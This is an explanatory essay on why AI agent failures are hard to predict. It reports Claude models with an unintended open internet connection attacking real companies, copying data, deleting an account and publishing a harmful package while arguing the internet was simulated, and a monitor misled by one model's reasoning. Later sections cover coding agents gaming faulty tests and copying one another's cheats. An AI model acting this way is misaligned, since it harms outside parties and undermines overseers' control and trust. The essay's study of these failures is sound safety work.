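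The search had missed some records. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access, including a fourth incident from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that this turned up no further case of similar severity.

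### Four models and the same fault

All four incidents happened in exercises from the same builder. In each, the model was told in its prompt that it lacked a connection it actually had, but the models responded differently.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in the harness blocked the command, and seven more attempts failed. It then entered a machine belonging to an outside party.

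Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag where it was supposed to look and came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It attacked that company in four runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it copied users' data and deleted an account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository that programmers around the world use. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its access details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Early in the run the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then argued that the internet it could see was simulated.

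The fourth model was for internal research. When its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, it searched for a replacement. It used about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it had reached was real, concluded that it was a replica, and broke into a company's system. It later identified the company as real and stopped.

| Model | How it described the outside systems | How the run ended |
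|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | It lost access to the system |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | The session ran out of time |
| Internal research model | A replica of the internet, later a real company | It stopped without being told to |

Someone who knew about the open connection, but not which model would run, could not have predicted these differences. Even knowing the model would not have been enough, because the original run ended unusually well. When Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it had stopped, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

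### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as a simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, its newest, had stopped on its own, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

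Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later on 31 August, still described a failure of operational security. It also said that the models had reasoned towards convenient conclusions and had been willing to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task.

By September Anthropic no longer accepted that a mistaken belief explained what had happened. It wrote that it should not have relied on what Claude said to make strong claims about what Claude believed. Anthropic changed its view because of experiments in which researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs, often after editing what the models had seen.

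In one experiment, fresh copies of Mythos 5 reviewed, one at a time, the results that the model had received during its original run. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the run. It could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently in the middle of the task.

In another test, the researchers added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If it had acted only because it sincerely believed the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have reduced the behaviour. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the model from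 publishing the package by the original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, so further proof that it was real made no difference. The model contacted the company's system in about 69% of replays. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a direct message from the operator reduced it to zero. So the same kind of cue could stop one model and have no effect on another.

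These experiments have limits. The replays began partway through runs that had already gone wrong, and Anthropic relied heavily on other language models to classify the results. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The company has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access. The model still went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The wrong setting that left a connection open in Irregular's exercises gave the models an opportunity, but it can't explain how they used that opportunity.

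### A barrier removed, then a mistake that grew

The open connection removed a barrier. It was either open or closed, so it did not get worse as the runs went on. Some of the models' conclusions, however, did reinforce themselves during the runs.

Researchers paused the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect anything real. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might. About 180 actions later the figure was about 15%, and it then fell to nearly zero. It jumped back to about 40% after the harness shortened the prompt for the second time. The first shortening had no such effect, so an engineer could not have relied on shortening the prompt to correct the mistake.

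Reminders wore off in a similar way. The researchers inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task, and varied how many turns the model took between the message and the next decision.

| Model turns after the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The instruction was still in the prompt each time, unlike the one that Yue's agent lost, but a few turns of the model's own activity outweighed it. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the two other runs it studied in depth. One changed token spreads through a text in a similar way, because in both cases the model's earlier output becomes part of the input for its next step.

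The mistaken conclusion could also mislead a system meant to catch such behaviour. Anthropic tested a language model as a monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning made the environment look simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

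### Which parts someone could have foreseen

The open connection was the easiest part to foresee. An engineer can check for one without knowing anything about the model, by trying to load a public web page from inside the test environment. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the runs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In its August account, the company said it had relied largely on the environment's configuration as its only defence.

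The prompt made that worse by stating as fact that there was no internet access. Because this was false, the models had a reason to explain away whatever they found. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead, because that instruction still applies if somebody leaves the connection open.

The models' reasoning was partly foreseeable. Anthropic had reported milder examples of both problems: Claude Fable 5 had argued itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' passwords when its task didn't call for it. But the company's tests before release did not show how severe such behaviour could be. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope.

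Once researchers had thought of that situation, they could simulate it and measure the behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of simulated runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. This time, models that concluded they were in a simulation were correct. The first search had found attacks in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate and the 82% can both be accurate, because the behaviour was rare across all the exercises but common in the circumstances that provoked it. The 82% is probably too high for ordinary conditions, since the program running the simulation actively tried to draw out bad behaviour.

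During training, Mythos 5 had also excused reckless or dishonest acts in about 0.025% of episodes by claiming, correctly, that the website or program it was using was not real. Anthropic suggests that so much practice in simulations may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure, but it found no single cause for the behaviour.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, but only one was trained on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't go on. In tests before release, the version trained without them scored slightly worse on alignment, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

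Nobody could realistically have predicted the exact course of the runs, because it depended on which real company happened to share a name with an invented one and which outside system leaked its access details. Mythos 5 published the package without having detected that the security company existed. But testers could have prevented the harm without predicting these details if they had known that the connection was open, or had tried an exercise in which the model could not succeed within the rules.

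## Why parts that work alone can fail together

The open internet connection in Irregular's exercises was a fault in one part of the system, and an engineer who examined that part could have found it. In other failures, every component does what its makers specified, and the harm comes from composition, the joining of parts such as models, tools and permissions into one system. An engineer can therefore predict correctly how each part will behave and still be wrong about the whole system.

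### Telephone features and a lost spacecraft

Telephone companies had this problem long before AI agents existed. *Feature Interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) reviews a decade of research on it. A feature is a function added to the core software, such as call waiting or call forwarding. Different developers usually write the features at different times and test each one alone or with one particular service. Features interact when one changes how another behaves.

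Suppose a customer has both call waiting, which tells her about a second incoming call, and a feature that forwards calls when her line is busy. If a second call arrives while she is talking, the network can't both hold it for her and send it elsewhere, so one of the features won't do what she expects. An engineer could find this clash by comparing the two features' descriptions.

Clashes that involve several customers are harder to find. For example, Anna has blocked outgoing calls to Carl, and Ben forwards his calls to Carl when he is busy. If Anna calls Ben while he is on the phone, forwarding her call connects her to the number she blocked, but refusing to forward it makes Ben's feature fail. This clash occurs even though neither feature has a bug and no customer has both. Calder and colleagues add that features may act at different stages of a call and in different places, inside or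 outside the network.

The office assistant could fail in the same way. The firm might forbid it to email a former employee, but it could still email a supplier whose mailbox forwards everything to that person. Testing the assistant or the mailbox alone would not reveal the problem.

Such clashes can also destroy equipment. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes one that investigators blamed for the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The lander's legs produced false signals as they unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected these signals and did not consider them a failure of the legs. The software's specification required it to treat the signals as a sign that the craft had landed, so it shut down the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed, although its legs, software and engines had all worked as specified.

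### Counting the combinations

Engineers could in principle test every combination of parts, but the number of combinations grows quickly. For an assistant with 20 tools, the counts are:

| What to test | Number |
|---|---|
| Single tools | 20 |
| Pairs of tools | 190 |
| Groups of three | 1,140 |
| Groups of any size from two to twenty | 1,048,555 |
| Sequences of ten tool calls | About 10¹³ |

At one test a second, testing the pairs would take about three minutes, testing the groups of three would take 19 minutes, and testing the sequences would take about 325,000 years. A 21st tool would add 20 pairs and 190 groups of three. These counts also leave out the contents of each tool call, so a payment of 5 euros and one of 50,000 count as the same step.

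Calder and colleagues report that many researchers handle the large number of feature combinations by first discarding those that seem unlikely to interact, then analysing the rest in detail. This filtering saves a great deal of work, but someone who wrongly thinks two features are unrelated will discard the pair without analysing it.

### Two safe agents and a forbidden result

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can each be unable to reach a forbidden result and still reach it together. The proof uses a list of abilities and a list of rules. Each rule states which abilities, when all are present, make a further one available. The closure of a set of abilities is everything that one can eventually get from it. An engineer finds it in three steps:

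1. Start with the abilities that the system has.
2. Find every rule whose required abilities are all in the set, and add what those rules produce.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

In Spera's example, a travel-booking system starts with only two abilities, understanding a request and looking up the customer's profile. After five rounds, it has twelve. The last, a discounted package, requires the abilities to book a flight, book a hotel and arrange insurance.

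A set of abilities counts as safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Suppose the firm divides the office assistant's work between two agents. One can change account numbers in the supplier file (ability *u*), and the other can pay any account listed in that file (ability *v*). The forbidden result *f* is a payment to a stranger, and the only rule is that *u* and *v* together make *f* possible.

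| Abilities | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| *u* | *u* | Yes |
| *v* | *v* | Yes |
| *u* and *v* | *u*, *v* and *f* | No |

Suppose one agent can edit a company's supplier file but can't move money, and a second can pay only the suppliers in that file. Together they can pay anyone, because the first can put a stranger's account number in the file. A program that checks each payment against the file would not stop them, because the account number would match. Accountants have long guarded against this fraud by giving the two jobs to different people, but this fails if the two cooperate, as connected agents are meant to.

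Two agents that are safe alone can fail together only if some rule needs two abilities at once. If every rule needed only one, an engineer could trace any result back to a single starting ability. Whichever agent had that ability could reach the result alone, so joining two safe agents would always be safe.

Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old. Logicians described the same closure in the 1970s, and security specialists have studied for decades how people combine permissions to gain access they should not have. He presents his contribution as applying these ideas to AI agents. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and his paper lists a provisional patent on the method, so he has a financial interest in its adoption. This interest matters little for the three-element proof, because readers can check it themselves, but it is a reason to be more cautious about how useful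 the method will be.

### What the closure leaves out

Given a complete list of rules, a computer can find the closure quickly, in time roughly proportional to the list's length. Undecidability isn't a problem here because the engineer has replaced the agents' programs with a finite list. The hard part is making the list complete. If nobody has noticed that changing the supplier file affects payments, that rule will be missing and the closure won't contain *f*. The method's guarantee applies only to the listed rules, so engineers still need coverage to know that the list is complete.

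In this model, rules can only require abilities to be present, so removing an ability never makes a safe set unsafe. Real systems differ. Summer Yue's email agent apparently became dangerous by losing an instruction, and an engineer could represent that loss in the model only by listing it as an ability. The closure also shows what agents could do, not what they will do, and connected agents can change one another's behaviour as well as pool their abilities.

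To see how common joint requirements are, Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed several abilities at once (47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other). A flight booking that needs both a price and a visa check would count. Most of these combinations were not dangerous. For one benchmark, a program inferred the requirements, and two people checked a tenth of the records. The figures suggest that engineers will often find joint requirements when they look for them, but the study did not count how many were unsafe.

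### Harness updates that are safe separately

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for harmful combinations of updates in an agent whose harness revises its own memory, instructions and tools as it gains experience. In the paper's example, everyone in an authorised group may use the bank accounts in the agent's memory. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a bank account to memory. Bob can use the account only after both updates.

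Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized language model, and generated updates with existing methods, without any attacker. They ran each request with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They kept a case only if the original harness was safe and each update alone was safe and still let the agent do its task. When the combination failed, they examined the agent's actions for evidence that both updates together caused the failure.

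They repeated the test with groups of three updates. A group qualified only if the agent behaved safely with every smaller combination of its updates, so any failure with the full group required all three.

| Benchmark | Pairs: cases that qualified | Pairs: failures | Threes: cases that qualified | Threes: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
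| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Too few to test | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The 43 failures of pairs and 18 of threes show that such combinations can arise without anyone designing them. They don't show how often this happens in real use, which Zhang and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate. The banking cases all used the same new tool and 60 versions of one request, to calculate a refund, so many of the 22 failures there may share a cause. On Agent Security Bench, the researchers chose tools that could have serious consequences, such as one that shuts down a system.

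Testing the whole harness after each update checks the parts together, but it can still miss failures. When Zhang and colleagues tried an existing method of this kind, it failed to catch 6 of the 22 banking failures. A test reveals an interaction only if one of its tasks makes the agent use the relevant parts together. An update can stay in memory for months without causing harm until a request combines it with another update.

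Checking the agent's actions during use reduced the failures further. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that keeps a list of suspected interactions, selected with help from a smaller language model. When all the parts of one interaction become active in the same decision, the monitor checks the agent's action before it takes effect. The monitor checked only about a third of the actions and stopped all but two of the 22 banking failures. Checking every action let one through but took about three times as long. Engineers using this monitor don't have to predict when an interaction will occur, but it has to be on the list.

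### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow believed that such failures were inevitable in some technologies, however hard people tried to be safe, so he called them normal accidents. He developed this theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*.

Perrow named two properties that make a system prone to these accidents. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another outside the usual sequence of operations. The other is tight coupling, which he defined as "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted in *When accidents are normal*, an essay on the theory). Complexity keeps operators from understanding what is happening, and tight coupling leaves them no time to work it out.

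The two agents with access to the supplier file form a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. They affect each other through a file that looks like ordinary storage, and a payment can go out within seconds of a change to an account number. If the firm held each payment overnight, the system would be just as complex but more loosely coupled, and an employee would have time to notice the change.

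Perrow also argued that safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. Leveson and colleagues agree that backups have this weakness, and give the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Its rocket joints had a main rubber seal with a backup behind it, and the failure of the first led to the failure of the second. The backup had also made managers more confident about launching in cold weather.

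Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects a similar problem when companies let AI agents repair faults in their computer systems. He thinks the agents will fix many faults but will eventually encounter one they can't fix, and make it worse by trying. The people who take over will have to understand both the original fault and what the agents did to it. Hochstein doesn't report a case of this happening.

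### The reply from high-reliability organisations

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that do dangerous work for years with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They attributed these safety records to technical expertise, stable procedures, close attention to small problems and a habit of learning from them. If they are right, accidents in complex systems are not inevitable.

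Leveson and colleagues find faults in this reply. The researchers chose organisations for their good records, so they can't tell whether the habits they observed caused those records. These organisations also understood their technology almost completely, and it changed slowly. A firm with an AI assistant has neither advantage, because nobody knows everything its model has learned and the developer may replace the model several times a year.

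They are equally critical of Perrow. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and commercial aircraft rarely crash. Mining ranks fairly low on his scale but has always been dangerous. Perrow acknowledged that his reasoning might be circular, because he may have judged a system's complexity partly by how often it had accidents.

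Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that normal accident theory does not appear testable. A long record without an accident can't refute it, because one may still happen. Whether an event counts as a normal accident also depends on where someone draws the system's boundary. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are poorly defined. Silvast and Kelman still want engineers to learn the theory, because they think designers too often ignore its warning.

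These objections make the theory a poor basis for claiming that AI agents are bound to have disasters. It doesn't predict when or how often disasters will happen, and it gives no clear way to tell which agents it covers. It is still a useful guide to what engineers should examine, especially because they can often change the properties Perrow identified. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time.

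The Mars Polar Lander also shows a gap in Perrow's theory, which defines accidents as starting with the failure of some part. None of the lander's parts failed, so making each one more reliable would not have saved it. Leveson and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, so engineers have to analyse the system as a whole, for example by starting from a possible harm and working out which interactions could cause it.

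### How many conditions a failure needs

Records of ordinary software faults are more encouraging. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examines how many conditions must occur together to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven's controller fails only when someone sets the power to high and the time to 20 minutes, the number is two. The paper analyses 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compares them with earlier studies of other software.

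Most failures took only one or two conditions to trigger, and none took more than six. Among 109 medical device recalls with sufficiently detailed records, testing every pair of settings could have revealed 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw took four conditions to trigger. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, over 70% of the documented failures took one or two.

This makes testing much easier, because each test covers many small combinations at once. For example, a device with 20 settings, each with 10 possible values, can be set in 10²⁰ ways. But if no failure needs more than four conditions, engineers only have to cover every combination of values for every four settings. There are 4,845 ways to choose four settings from 20, and each choice has 10⁴ combinations of values, for a total of 48,450,000. A single test fixes all 20 settings, so it covers 4,845 of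 these combinations, and at least 10,000 tests are needed. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 would be enough in practice. A computer can generate that many automatically.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute where Kuhn works, calls this kind of testing "effectively exhaustive" but says it can't guarantee finding every defect. Failures that need many conditions may also be missing from the records because they are rare, or because nobody worked out what caused them. Kuhn and colleagues found some evidence against this worry. Failures in released products were easier to trigger than those in software still under development, even though the faults left at release might be expected to need unusual combinations.

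### Whether the pattern holds for learning systems

Kuhn and colleagues attach two conditions to their result. Each input should have only a few distinct values, and the software's behaviour should not depend on complicated sequences of events. An AI agent meets neither condition. Its main input is text, which can take far more than a few values, and its behaviour depends on the order of events, as when reminders to Mythos 5 lost their effect after a few turns.

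When an input has too many values to test, engineers sort the values into classes and test one from each. This works if every value in a class produces the same kind of behaviour. For example, a payment program that correctly handles an invoice for 300 euros will probably handle one for 310. Language models are less dependable. Kelly and colleagues found models that failed one variant of a question but passed the others.

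A single successful test is also weaker evidence when a model acts partly by chance. If a combination causes harm in 1% of runs, an engineer needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. Even in software with no learned parts, testing every pair of values can miss faults. Kuhn and colleagues cite tests of a planning program on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, where this method found over 80% of some kinds of planning fault but only about half of the faults in the program's engine and interface.

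Zhang and colleagues found failures that needed two or three updates, which fits the pattern in ordinary software. But they tested only pairs and triples, so they can't tell whether some failures need more. Triples failed at a lower rate than pairs, but a large system contains more of them. For illustration, 20 tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If the rates from Agent Security Bench applied, 1.5% for pairs and 0.5% for triples, about 3 pairs and 6 triples would fail.

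Combinatorial testing should still help with the parts of an agent that have a few distinct settings. Each of the assistant's 20 tools can be on or off. To cover every on-or-off pattern for every three tools, an engineer needs at least 2³ = 8 set-ups, and probably two or three times as many in practice. Running 24 set-ups 300 times each on the same task would take 7,200 runs, which a computer could do unattended. These runs would show whether having the tools available changes what the assistant does on that task. But the assistant may not use a tool that is switched on, and the tests will miss a harmful combination if the task never leads the assistant to use those tools together.

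## How learning systems change one another's behaviour

Two agents can reach a forbidden result by combining their abilities, even if each behaves exactly as it did alone. Learning systems can also change one another's behaviour, because one system's output becomes part of another's input. Suppose the printing company gets its own AI agent, which negotiates prices with the firm's office assistant every month. Each agent adjusts its offers in response to what the other did before. An engineer who has measured how the assistant bargains with a fixed opponent may not know how it will bargain with one that keeps adjusting.

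Game theorists studied such opponents long before language models existed, using games simple enough for exact results.

### Rational players who cannot predict each other

In one of these games, Alice and Bob each place a coin heads up or tails up without seeing the other's choice. If the coins match, Bob gives Alice a prize, and if they don't, she gives him one. When every prize is a dollar, the best either can do is to choose at random with equal odds, and each can predict that the other will do so. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

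Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, change the prizes. Two heads might win Alice an ice cream and two tails a milkshake, and neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. They play once a day. If they care only about that day's prize, the argument runs as follows:

1. If Alice expects Bob to play tails, she will certainly play tails.
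2. If Bob predicts well, he will foresee this and play heads, so Alice's prediction was wrong.
3. Both can therefore predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random.
4. A rational player chooses at random only if both options seem exactly equally good. The players' tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, but the history of play allows only a finite number of predictions, so the chance of an exact tie is zero.

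Foster and Young extend the proof to players who plan ahead. They consider two-player games in which one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to choose at random among all their moves. If the payoffs include small random differences that each player keeps private, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other. The average squared error of that player's forecasts doesn't shrink to zero, whatever method of learning the players use.

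The theorem covers players who see only each other's actions. An engineer with access to both agents could run copies of them, which the players can't do. The proof also assumes that a rational player chooses by chance only between equally good options, but language models often choose partly by chance even when one option is better. Foster and Young add that someone watching the game may still find regular averages. For example, each player might assume that the other will play heads as often as in the past, and choose the best reply. In games like this one, the long-run shares of heads and tails then approach the equilibrium, even though the players don't learn to predict each other.

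Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that players can learn to predict one another if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. They called this a grain of truth. The condition is hard to meet because each player's strategy depends on their beliefs about the other's. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes a class of strategies that meets it for any game a computer can represent. A computer can only approximate these strategies, through guesses that eventually stop changing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an earlier thesis that takes a similar approach, describes its solution as "purely theoretical".

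### Learning that never settles

Real players learn by simpler methods. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated a method that economists consider a reasonable approximation of how people learn in games. Alice and Bob play the same game repeatedly, with 50 possible moves each. Alice keeps a score, *Q*, for every move and updates it by the rule

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + the move's average payoff against Bob's current mix of moves.

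She then plays each move with a probability proportional to e^(*βQ*), and Bob does the same with his own scores.

The number *α* sets how fast the players forget. If it is 0.1, a payoff from ten rounds ago counts about 35% as much as a new one, and if it is 0.01, about 90% as much. The number *β* sets how strongly they favour the move with the best score. If two moves score 10 and 8, a player chooses the better one 55% of the time when *β* is 0.1 and 98% of the time when *β* is 2.

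Galla and Farmer drew the payoffs at random. When Alice's gains were close to Bob's losses and both players forgot quickly, their strategies settled down. When their payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long, the strategies typically kept changing. Some pairs repeated a cycle, while others became chaotic, meaning that two almost identical starting points led to completely different histories even though the learning rule involved no chance. In the most complicated cases, a player could favour a move for a while and then play it with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷².

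An observer can sometimes predict a chaotic game by finding similar moments in its past and checking what happened next. This works if a few numbers can describe the state of play. If it takes many, no practical amount of data will contain a close enough match. Galla and Farmer argue that even then, an observer can use the players' payoffs and the ratio *α*/*β* to estimate beforehand whether play will settle.

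Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that adding players makes settling less likely. If payoffs are unrelated and each player has a very large number of moves, play settles into a single stable pattern only when

*α*/*β* > √(e(*p* − 1)),

where *p* is the number of players and e is about 2.718. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.5 for 101. At the same *β*, a group of 101 would have to forget ten times as fast as a pair. If the players have goals in common and long memories, play usually does settle, but in one of several possible patterns.

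These results come from randomly generated games and one learning rule. The office assistant doesn't keep a table of scores, so an engineer can't read *α* and *β* from its settings and look up whether its negotiations with the printer's agent will settle.

### What chaos leaves predictable

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, studied a crowd of drivers who choose between two routes, each of which gets slower as more people use it. Let *x* be the share of drivers on route 1 today and *x*′ the share tomorrow. The drivers learn by a version of the same rule, which one can write as

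ln(*x*′/(1 − *x*′)) = (1 − *σ*) × ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) − *a*(*x* − *b*).

Here *b* is the share of drivers on route 1 at which both routes take equally long, *a* is how strongly the drivers react, and *σ* is how fast they forget. If more than *b* took route 1 today, the last term pushes drivers away from it tomorrow, and when *a* is large, too many of them switch.

The table applies the formula to drivers who forget nothing, with *b* at 40% and *a* at 35, from two nearly equal starting points.

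| Day | Share on route 1, starting at 20% | Share on route 1, starting at 21% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 22% | 18% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 15% | 31% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 54% | 19% |
| Average | 41% | 38% |

By day 10 a difference of one percentage point has grown to 35 points, so a forecaster with slightly wrong data can't predict how busy route 1 will be. But both averages are close to 40%. When *σ* is zero, the logarithm on the left changes by −*a*(*x* − *b*) each day. The logarithm stays within limits, so deviations above and below 40% must cancel out in the long run. Chaos therefore makes it impossible to predict actions far ahead, but an average can still be easy to forecast.

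The average travel cost may matter more than the average traffic on each route. In the first column, total travel cost over the ten days is about 70% higher than if exactly 40% had used route 1 every day. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) proved in *The route to chaos in routing games* that as the population grows, the average cost approaches its worst possible value for almost every starting point, even though the average traffic on each route still matches the equilibrium exactly.

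Forgetting can remove the chaos. Bielawski and colleagues show that when drivers react strongly enough, the traffic almost always settles into a two-day cycle if *b* lies between (1 − *σ*)/(2 − *σ*) and 1/(2 − *σ*). When *σ* is 0.5, this range runs from 33% to 67%, which includes the 40% in the example. When *σ* is 0.25, it runs from 43% to 57%, which excludes 40%, so the traffic in the example remains chaotic if drivers react strongly. When *σ* is 0.5, almost all the drivers in the example end up on route 1 one day and route 2 the next. Their routes are predictable, but they spend about twice as much as they would at the equilibrium.

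### Cheating that spreads between coding agents

Language models can affect one another without competing and without any change to their weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments on six commercial models. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in writing beforehand. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round in which it submitted work.

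Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which had the wrong expected answer. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as honest if it reported the fault or submitted a correct solution, which would fail the faulty test. It counted as cheating if it wrote code that passed the faulty test, for example by recognising the test's input and returning the wrong answer.

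When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file listing what their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the file was empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence given only to the teams, which said that any code that passed the tests the agents could see would count as accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents with an empty file and without the sentence.

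Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the file as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated. Among those who saw only honest work, 4% did. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the file included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that a cheat also shows them a way to pass the faulty test, which they could not pass honestly.

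Agents that had seen a cheat accepted could go on to cheat on new work. When given a new problem with an empty file in the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with the previous agent's notes but not its conversation, where the figures were 39% and 32%.

An engineer who had tested these models only individually would have badly underestimated how often they cheated in teams. But the behaviour was regular enough that someone who had tested a small team, with and without an accepted cheat in its file, could have accurately forecast the rate of cheating in the next one.

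### A cheat in a network of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. The networks didn't label any code as accepted. Vaid planted 64 honest agents and one that cheated in every round. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did so three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

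When planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, 12% cheated after three rounds instead of 30%. In small teams with unlabelled work, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective when the cheat was labelled "accepted". In one experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

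Cheating doesn't always spread. On the second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Engineers can't safely assume that other Claude models would do the same. In a study Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

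Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. The 94% figure is therefore a forecast for that model in that kind of team. The experiments don't show how often a first cheat appears in ordinary use.

### A listener and a recording

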